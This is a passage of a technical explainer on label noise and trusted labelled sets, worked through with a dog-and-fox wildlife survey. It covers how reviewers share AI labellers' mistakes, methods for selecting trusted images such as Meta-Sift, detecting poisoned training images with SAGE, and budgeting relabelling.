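The measured pool noise is the share of photographs on which the trusted and weak labels disagree. This measure is too low when the errors are shared, because the 60 accepted mistakes are counted as correct weak labels, and too high when the errors are independent, because 48 correct weak labels are counted as mistakes.

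Both figures follow from a formula in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), which deals with people checking a model's answers. Write θ for the share of weak labels that are correct, s for the share of correct labels that reviewers accept and α for the share of wrong labels that they accept. Then:

measured accuracy = sθ + α(1 − θ)

With θ at 0.80, shared errors (s = 1, α = 0.30) give 0.86. Independent errors (s = 0.94, α = 0.06) give 0.764. Solving for θ recovers the true accuracy in both cases:

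θ = (measured accuracy − α) / (s − α)

Using this requires good estimates of s and α, which can't be derived from the gold error rate alone. If the errors are shared but are treated as independent at a rate of 6%, the correction changes the survey's measured noise rate from 14% to 9.1%, which is further from the true rate of 20%.

The problem can be completely hidden when the zoologist repeats some of the software's mistakes and also makes new ones. With two classes, the measured noise is exactly right whenever half of the zoologist's mistakes match the software's. For example, suppose the software mislabels 20% of the items, and the zoologist accepts 30% of those wrong labels and changes 7.5% of the correct ones. The gold error rate is then 12%, but the measured noise is still 20%.

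### Counting disagreements to fill the matrix

A simple way to estimate a transition matrix is to count how often each trusted label appears with each weak label. Suppose the survey has equal numbers of dogs and foxes, and the software mislabels 20% of each. The counts then give:

| | True matrix | Shared errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak label matches the class | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.764 |
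| Weak label is the other class | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.236 |
| Prediction when the true dog probability is 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Prediction for a certain dog | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |

Errors that the trusted set shares with the weak labels make the labeling software look more reliable than it is. The final classifier therefore treats some of the label noise as real uncertainty and gives "dog" a probability of only 92% for a photograph that certainly shows a dog. Independent errors make the classifier overconfident, as the symmetric errors did in the earlier dog and fox example. Neither kind of error changes any decisions here.

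Shared errors change decisions when they all go in one direction. If reviewers accept the software's label for 60% of the foxes it mistook for dogs, and correct every dog it mistook for a fox, the gold error rate is again 6%, but the decision boundary moves from a dog probability of 0.50 to 0.43.

Gold Loss Correction, the method of Hendrycks and colleagues, averages a classifier's predictions instead of counting labels, which can remove the effect of shared errors. If the software's mistakes are random within each class, no feature separates the mislabelled foxes from the rest, so the classifier makes similar predictions for all of them. The average is then 0.764, as with independent errors. But if the software mislabels young foxes in particular, the classifier learns to predict "dog" for them, and averaging gives the same overly favourable result as counting.

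Shared errors have one advantage over independent ones in label correction. A corrector that reproduced the reviewers' decisions exactly would leave 60,000 of the software's 200,000 mistakes in the pool, but it wouldn't make any correct labels wrong. The danger is that the people running the survey would believe it had removed all the mistakes.

### How often people accept wrong suggestions

An acceptance rate of 30% is realistic, but the rate depends heavily on the type of mistake. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 crowd workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. Each screen showed a figure "according to the AI", but the researchers had prepared these figures by hand to control the errors.

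| Error in the suggestion | Participants who accepted it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 18% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | about 23% |
| Number that broke the task's definitions | 69% |

Reviewers caught most slips but missed most mistakes that they could recognise only by understanding the rules. If the software's 200 mistakes per 1,000 photographs were half slips and half misunderstandings of the rules, then at these rates reviewers would accept 18 of the 100 slips and 69 of the 100 misunderstandings. The trusted set's error rate would be 8.7%, and about four fifths of its wrong labels would come from misunderstood rules. Errors in accepted suggestions are therefore likely to be concentrated in one region as well as shared with the weak labels.

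Reviewers also rejected correct suggestions. For one table, only 21% of them accepted the suggested figure, which was correct but required knowledge of two accounting methods to confirm.

Beck and colleagues found that a bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no meaningful effect. Whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong didn't matter either. Participants made fewer corrections when they had to give the correct value for each suggestion they rejected, presumably because rejecting took more work. People with a more favourable attitude to AI accepted more wrong suggestions. Experts might do better than crowd workers, although their knowledge of the rules would help only if it is correct.

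Suggestions from a real language model also strongly influence annotators. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had five annotators assign themes to each excerpt from community conversations. Without suggestions, the overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40%. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels, it rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented them. Annotators were no faster with suggestions, but they felt more confident.

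When the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, the overlap that counted only unanimous labels rose from 8% to 38%. This increase shows that a majority vote offers little protection when all the voters have seen the same suggestion. Such agreement would look like evidence of quality to someone auditing the trusted set. Because the task was subjective, the increase doesn't show how many of the accepted labels were wrong.

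### Why the same annotators can't test the result

If the reviewers also label the test set, a model scores higher by repeating their mistakes, as with the held-out trusted labels in the label-correction example. With the shared errors above, a perfect classifier scores 94%. If the accepted mistakes follow a pattern that a network can learn, a classifier that repeats them scores 100%, although its true accuracy is 94%.

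Schroeder and colleagues measured this effect by scoring GPT-4 with F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from unassisted annotators, but the same output scored 0.79 against labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions. Llama, a second language model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way.

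*To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) distinguishes a model's agreement with the truth from its agreement with the human reference labels, which such a test treats as the same. A model can improve on the second without improving on the first. The gap can be large even in established benchmarks. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) found errors in about 42% of the labels in two evaluation sets that pair English sentences with logical formulas, and correcting them shifted model scores by up to 23 points.

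A larger test set from the same reviewers would only measure the wrong quantity more precisely. The survey needs some labels from people who haven't seen the software's output. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset for identifying characteristics of speakers from their words, revealed the model's labels only after annotators had made their first judgements. This removes the influence of the model's suggestion but doesn't correct a misconception the annotator already had. If the zoologist thinks young foxes are dogs, someone who learned to identify them elsewhere has to check the labels.

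### Correcting language-model labels with imperfect human labels

Social scientists face the same problem when they use a language model to label thousands of documents and a human-labelled sample to correct the resulting statistics. The correction usually treats the human labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) covers the case where the human labels also contain errors.

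*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) uses no trusted set and instead combines several imperfect labels for each item, which may differ in accuracy and may all be biased. Its central assumption is that the labels' errors are independent given the true label and the item's recorded features. Label sources may share a cause of error only if the data include that cause. For example, if two annotators mislabel young foxes, the survey would need to record each animal's age.

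A simple two-class calculation shows why independence matters. Call 1 minus twice a labeller's error rate its reliability, and call 1 minus twice the disagreement rate of two labellers their agreement score. If errors are independent and equally likely in both classes, the agreement score of two labellers is the product of their reliabilities. With three labellers A, B and C, this gives:

(reliability of A)² = score(A, B) × score(A, C) / score(B, C)

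Suppose A is the software, with a 20% error rate, and B is a reviewer, with a 6% error rate. C is a second program with a 10% error rate, and its errors are unrelated to those of the other two. If the reviewer works independently, the three scores are 0.528, 0.48 and 0.704, and the formula correctly gives the software a reliability of 0.6.

If all the reviewer's mistakes come from accepting the software's wrong suggestions, the agreement score between the reviewer and the software rises to 0.72. The formula then gives an error rate of 15% for the software and −1.4% for the reviewer. A negative error rate is impossible, so in this case the people running the survey would notice that something was wrong.

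A weaker overlap between the reviewer's mistakes and the software's would go unnoticed, because the formula would give plausible error rates. If the reviewer shares 45 of 60 mistakes with the software and makes the other 15 alone, the formula estimates an error rate of 16.5% for the software and 0.8% for the reviewer. The reviewer's real error rate is more than seven times as high as the formula's estimate.

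## Building or cleaning the trusted set

Reweighting, matrix and correction methods all use the zoologist's labels as given. A project can improve those labels first, by rechecking some of them or by spending its labelling budget differently. If the project has no expert, an algorithm can select a trusted set from the pool.

### Trusted sets picked by an algorithm

The simplest rule is to trust examples that the model already fits well. FaMUS (2021), a reweighting method, picks low-loss examples from the pool. *Learning Fast Sample Re-weighting Without Reward Data* (2021) proposes FSR, which stores some past training examples and uses them as the trusted set. FSR favours examples that the model fits well after one more training step. Early in training, the model is poor and the store may contain many wrong labels, so FSR trains for a few epochs before it applies learned weights.

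Hoang, Belagiannis and colleagues (2022), in *Maximising the Utility of Validation Sets for Imbalanced Noisy-label Meta-learning*, argue that easy examples are not necessarily useful ones. Their method looks for trusted images that are correctly labelled, evenly spread over the classes and able to influence many pool images:

1. **Low loss.** The algorithm keeps pool images with a low loss whose label agrees with the model's average prediction over recent epochs. It draws 200 of these at random from each class.
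2. **Influence.** From each 200, it picks the 50 that would do most to raise the weights of other images with the same label. It measures influence by multiplying the similarity of two images' features by the similarity of their error signals, the same two factors that set the weights in the method of Ren and colleagues. Each remaining image counts only its most influential trusted image, so there is little to gain from picking 50 near-copies.
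3. **Resemblance.** Of those 50, it keeps the one, five or ten whose features most resemble those of other images with the same label.
4. **Training.** The model trains with this trusted set, and the algorithm regularly picks a new one.

The third step is necessary because the second tends to select mislabelled examples. If a photograph of a fox is labelled "dog" and the model gives "fox" a higher probability, the photograph has a large gradient and so appears influential. The third step tends to drop it because it looks unlike most other photographs labelled "dog". A photograph of a young fox would probably pass the third step if many of the other photographs labelled "dog" also showed young foxes.

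Spreading out the trusted images made the largest difference. On CIFAR-10 with 40% asymmetric noise, a small network reached 56.6% accuracy when the algorithm maximised total influence and 89.3% when it counted only the most influential image. Adding the resemblance check raised accuracy to 89.8%. Hoang and colleagues explain that maximising total influence can draw most of the trusted images from one region, which leads the model to overfit wrong labels.

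Hoang and colleagues also found that picking the images with the most confident predictions worked less well than picking at random, though their full selection rule did better than random. In *Set a Thief to Catch a Thief*, picking several kinds of easy-looking images also worked less well than picking at random, and no selection rule beat a random sample.

### Accuracy with up to 45% wrong trusted labels

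With 80% uniform noise in the pool, 20% to 45% of the selected trusted labels were wrong by the end of training. Accuracy was still close to that of Distill, which has a similar training procedure but uses randomly chosen images with correct labels. With ten trusted images per class, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.0% with the selected set and 93.7% with Distill. On CIFAR-100, it was 74.7% with the selected set, 75.5% with Distill, and 46.7% with FSR, which also selects its own trusted set.

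Hoang and colleagues partly blame the wrong trusted labels for the small loss on CIFAR-100. The comparison with smaller trusted sets supports them:

| Trusted images per class | CIFAR-100, uniform 80%: correct labels | CIFAR-100, uniform 80%: selected set | CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40%: correct labels | CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40%: selected set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.1% | 73.6% | 93.2% | 93.6% |
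| 5 | 73.6% | 74.5% | 94.5% | 94.1% |
| 10 | 75.5% | 74.7% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

With only one image per class, the choice of image matters so much that a well-chosen image with a doubtful label works better than a random one with a correct label. With ten, random images cover the class better, and correct labels matter more than careful selection. Going from one to ten images per class improved the selected set's result by only about one point.

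These figures don't show how much the wrong labels reduced accuracy, because the two trusted sets also differ in how their images were chosen and whether they change during training. A direct test would keep the selected images and correct their labels.

Images that belonged to none of the ten classes did no visible harm when they were selected by mistake. In tests where the pool contained such images, they made up as much as 40% of the selected set, yet the method beat Distill by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Hoang and colleagues suggest that these images may act as a mild regulariser. Another possible reason is that a trusted image mainly affects pool images that resemble it. A badger labelled "fox" would then mainly affect how the model labels badgers, which the survey doesn't cover.

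Automatic selection is most useful when some classes are rare. On a version of CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise and a largest class 200 times the size of the smallest, the method reached 61.6% accuracy, compared with 49.5% for FSR. But the method needs enough images to choose from, so Hoang and colleagues left out the most unbalanced versions of CIFAR-100, where the rarest classes had fewer than ten images.

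### Meta-Sift: finding the split that fails

Meta-Sift, the selection method of Zeng and colleagues, uses the fact that wrong labels are hard to predict from correct ones. It divides the data into two parts so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. If B is the training part and θ(B) is the model trained on it, the method chooses B to maximise:

sum over all examples outside B of the loss of θ(B)

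B must contain at least half of the data and the same number of examples from each class. Without the minimum size, the algorithm could make the model fail by giving it almost no training data.

Take 100 young foxes in the survey's pool, 70 labelled "fox" and 30 labelled "dog". Suppose the model treats them all alike, learns the label frequencies in the training part, and gives a label that it has not seen on young foxes a probability of 2%:

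| Split | Training part | Test part | Total test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels set apart | 70 "fox" | 30 "dog" | 117 |
| Random | 49 "fox", 21 "dog" | 21 "fox", 9 "dog" | 18 |

The algorithm selects the first split, which leaves only correct labels in the training part. But the calculation doesn't depend on which label is right. If 70 of the young foxes were labelled "dog", the same rule would keep those 70 and set aside the 30 correct ones. Zeng and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the examples in each class are bad. This example suggests that fewer than half must also be bad in every group of similar photographs.

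Testing every possible split would mean training a model for each, so Meta-Sift uses an approximation. A small network uses each example's loss to compute a weight between 0 and 1 for how firmly the example belongs in the training part, much as in Meta-Weight-Net. The classifier first trains on all the data for one epoch. In a second epoch, the algorithm adjusts the weighting network after each batch to increase the loss on the low-weight part. Meta-Sift repeats this process with different random seeds, each time scoring a randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred copy of each image. The images with the highest average weight in each class become the trusted set.

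In one test on CIFAR-10, averaging greatly increased the number of images that could be supplied without a mislabeled one. A single run could supply 1,550 and five runs 5,170. Without the altered copies, the number was only 280.

### What the 100% precision covers

Zeng and colleagues used Meta-Sift to pick 1,000 images from each of several poisoned datasets: CIFAR-10, traffic signs, celebrity faces and parts of ImageNet. They tested up to 12 attack settings per dataset, with attacks that changed labels, pixels or both. Meta-Sift picked no bad images. It also picked none when they raised the share of bad examples to 40% on CIFAR-10, or when an attacker who knew the method added noise to disguise the bad images.

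Older selection rules did far worse, partly because each works only for some kinds of corruption. One of them selects images with a high loss early in training, because backdoored images tend to have a low loss. But images with randomly flipped labels tend to have a high loss, so the rule selects them too. With 20% of CIFAR-10 labels flipped, about 90% of the labels in the resulting trusted set were wrong.

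Once half of the labels in CIFAR-10 were randomly flipped, about 12% of the labels Meta-Sift picked were wrong, even though the correct label was still about nine times as common in the data as any single wrong one. The method also works only when it selects a small share of the data, and Zeng and colleagues put the safe share at about 5% across their attacks. That would be 50,000 photographs in the wildlife survey, far more than the zoologist labelled.

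The attack most relevant to ordinary labelling mistakes relabelled 1,000 CIFAR-10 cats as dogs. These errors are one-sided, but Zeng and colleagues chose the cats at random, so most cats of any kind kept the right label. They did not test consistent mislabelling of one kind of cat, and the fox example suggests Meta-Sift could fail there.

On CIFAR-10 with noisy labels, Meta-Weight-Net performed about as well using images selected by Meta-Sift as it did using a separate clean set, so it avoided the loss of more than nine points that 20 wrong labels in 100 had caused.

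### How well people spot corrupted images

Zeng and colleagues also asked 48 professional annotators from three labelling companies to look for bad examples. Each annotator inspected one of 16 sets of 1,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, and three annotators inspected each set. In every set, 10% of the images were corrupted.

| What the attack changed | Bad examples that annotators missed |
|---|---|
| Label only | 8.3% |
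| Label and pixels | 10.8% |
| Pixels only | over 86% |

The annotators also rejected 9.1% of the good images. If they inspect 1,000 images, 100 of them with wrong labels, they keep about eight of the mislabeled images and 818 of the correctly labeled ones, so the error rate falls from 10% to 1%. If the 100 bad images have altered pixels instead, their share falls only from 10% to about 9.5%. These images have the right label and look normal, so a person has little to notice.

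The 8.3% is probably optimistic for a wildlife survey. Zeng and colleagues changed labels to a random other class, which creates obvious errors, such as a ship labeled as a frog. In the greenhouse gas study by Beck and colleagues, people caught most careless mistakes but missed most errors that they could find only by understanding the definitions. The errors a second zoologist would look for in labels of young foxes are more like this second kind.

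### Using the bad examples as evidence

When an inspection finds a bad example, most projects remove or correct it and keep no record. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) uses known bad examples to find others like them. It targets attacks that change an image's pixels but leave its label correct. On CIFAR-10, it starts from as few as 22 verified images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

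A network trained on a different dataset measures how similar each training image is to the 22. The image's score is the share of poisoned examples among them, weighted by similarity:

score = (total weight of the poisoned examples) / (total weight of all examples)

The method removes an image if its score is at least 0.5. If the image were equally similar to all 22 examples, 2 of them poisoned, its score would be 2/22, or about 0.09. To reach 0.5, the average poisoned example must have ten times the weight of the average clean one.

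The method found an average of at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every CIFAR-10 setting against three attacks aimed at a single test image. It removed at most 2% of the training data, but a third to a half of the removed images were clean. After this removal, the attacks succeeded in at most 5% of trials. Four backdoor attacks were harder to stop, and the most resistant still worked on 46% of test images, down from 94%.

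Han and colleagues also used Meta-Sift to find poisoned images, by discarding the 1,000 images it ranked lowest. This removed at most 21% of the poisoned images. A method can be very good at selecting 1,000 trustworthy images but poor at finding the bad ones, because it can leave every doubtful image out of its selection.

The choice of clean examples mattered too. When Han and colleagues drew them at random instead of evenly from each class, the number of clean images removed by mistake rose from about 200 to at least 1,500. They did not test what happens if one of the "clean" examples is poisoned. With only two clean examples per class, one poisoned example would make up half of the evidence for its class.

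The idea might also work for label errors, although this is untested. If a colleague finds three young foxes that the zoologist labelled as dogs, the colleague could use them to search the trusted set for similar cases. These three errors are more informative than three more correct labels because they show where the zoologist goes wrong.

### One label each or three votes

For comparing models at an ε of 20%, 3,000 single labels were worth more than three votes on each of 1,000 photographs. The formula behind that comparison, about M(1 − 2ε)² correct labels for M noisy ones, also covers other error rates if there are two classes and the errors are independent. At an ε of 10%, the single labels are worth 1,920 correct ones and the majority labels only about 890:

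| ε | Error rate after three votes | Value of 3,000 single labels | Value of 1,000 majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 2,430 | 971 |
| 10% | 2.8% | 1,920 | 891 |
| 20% | 10.4% | 1,080 | 627 |
| 30% | 21.6% | 480 | 323 |
| 40% | 35.2% | 120 | 88 |

Single labels are worth more at every error rate below one half. To see why, write r for 1 − 2ε. A vote of three turns r into r(3 − r²)/2, so 1,000 majority labels are worth 1,000 × r²(3 − r²)²/4, while 3,000 single labels are worth 3,000 × r². Dividing the first by the second gives:

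(3 − r²)² / 12

This ratio rises from one third when the labels are perfect towards an upper limit of three quarters as ε approaches one half. Dorner and Hardt's proof leads to the same advice.

Voting takes fewer labels if a third is requested only when the first two disagree. At an ε of 10%, they disagree on 18% of photographs, so each photograph needs 2.18 labels on average and the budget covers 1,376 photographs. These are worth about 1,230 correct labels, which is more than 890 but well below 1,920.

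Repeated labels are the better choice when there are few photographs to label. If only 1,000 are available, labeling each one once is worth as much as having 640 correct labels, and it leaves 2,000 labels in the budget unused. Using those for two more votes on each photograph raises the figure to 891.

Majority labels can also be better if the method can fit each trusted label separately. A corrector that copies the label of the single nearest trusted photograph passes on a 10% error rate from single labels but only 2.8% from majority labels. If the corrector averages over neighbours, the advantage disappears. Suppose it uses nine labels either way, and all the neighbours show the same animal as the photograph being corrected. With one label on each of nine photographs, the majority is wrong 0.09% of the time. With three votes on each of three photographs, it is wrong 0.23% of the time, because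 two wrong majorities of 2 to 1 can outvote a unanimous correct one.

A few repeated labels are worth buying in any case, because the error rate can't be estimated from one label per example. If two people independently label 200 photographs and disagree on 36 of them, or 18%, then solving 2ε(1 − ε) = 0.18 gives each person an error rate ε of about 10%. This estimate is too low if both people make the same mistakes.

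### Choosing which labels to recheck

Rechecking every label is often too expensive, and rechecking at random wastes most of the effort on labels that are already correct. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* proposes to rank the labels first. A trained model predicts class probabilities for each image, and the image's priority is:

priority = (loss of the current label) − (entropy of the prediction)

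The entropy is high when the model is unsure. Subtracting it moves ambiguous images down the list, because people may need many votes to agree on them. Three photographs from the survey show the effect:

| Current label | Prediction (cat, dog, fox) | Loss | Entropy | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2%, 3%, 95% | 3.51 | 0.23 | 3.27 |
| Dog | 5%, 40%, 55% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
| Fox | 2%, 3%, 95% | 0.05 | 0.23 | −0.18 |

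Annotators start with the image at the top of the list and add labels until one class has the most votes, counting the original label as a vote. They work down the list this way until the budget runs out.

The experiments simulated this process on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with about 51 human labels each, and on 26,684 chest X-rays. The new labels came from the distribution of human answers for each image, so they could be wrong too. Starting from 15% wrong labels on CIFAR-10, rechecking images in the order ranked by an ordinary classifier took 2.5 times fewer new labels than random rechecking to reach 90% correct. On the X-rays, which started at 12.7% wrong, it took three times fewer. The largest reduction reported was fourfold.

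Correcting the labels also improved the models trained on them. When 30% of the training labels were wrong, a classifier reached 64.1% accuracy. This rose to 68.4% after annotators rechecked about a third of the images, and to 70.9% when a network that had first learned from unlabelled images ranked the images for rechecking. With perfect labels, accuracy would have been 73.6%.

*Active label cleaning* recommends cleaning evaluation labels to an acceptable level before cleaning any training labels. A trusted set used to choose between models is evaluation data, and the earlier example of two wrongly ranked classifiers shows how much cleaning it may need. On the noisy labels, the worse classifier led by 0.6 points. After annotators rechecked the top-ranked 10% of labels, 87% of which had been wrong, the two classifiers were nearly tied. After they rechecked 20%, the better one led by 0.6 points,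 although its true lead was 4.2 points.

If the threefold reduction carried over to the zoologist's 1,000 labels, a colleague could find 40 of the 50 mistakes by rechecking about 270 photographs instead of 800. This is realistic only if the mistakes are scattered. If the software and the zoologist both label young foxes as dogs, a model trained on their labels will also label them as dogs, and those photographs will end up near the bottom of the list.

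It therefore makes sense to spend part of the budget on random checks. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 trusted photographs show young foxes labelled as dogs. A random check of 100 photographs has an 88% chance of including at least one. If the colleague knows what a young fox looks like, one may be enough to reveal the wrong definition, and the team can then recheck every trusted photograph that resembles it.
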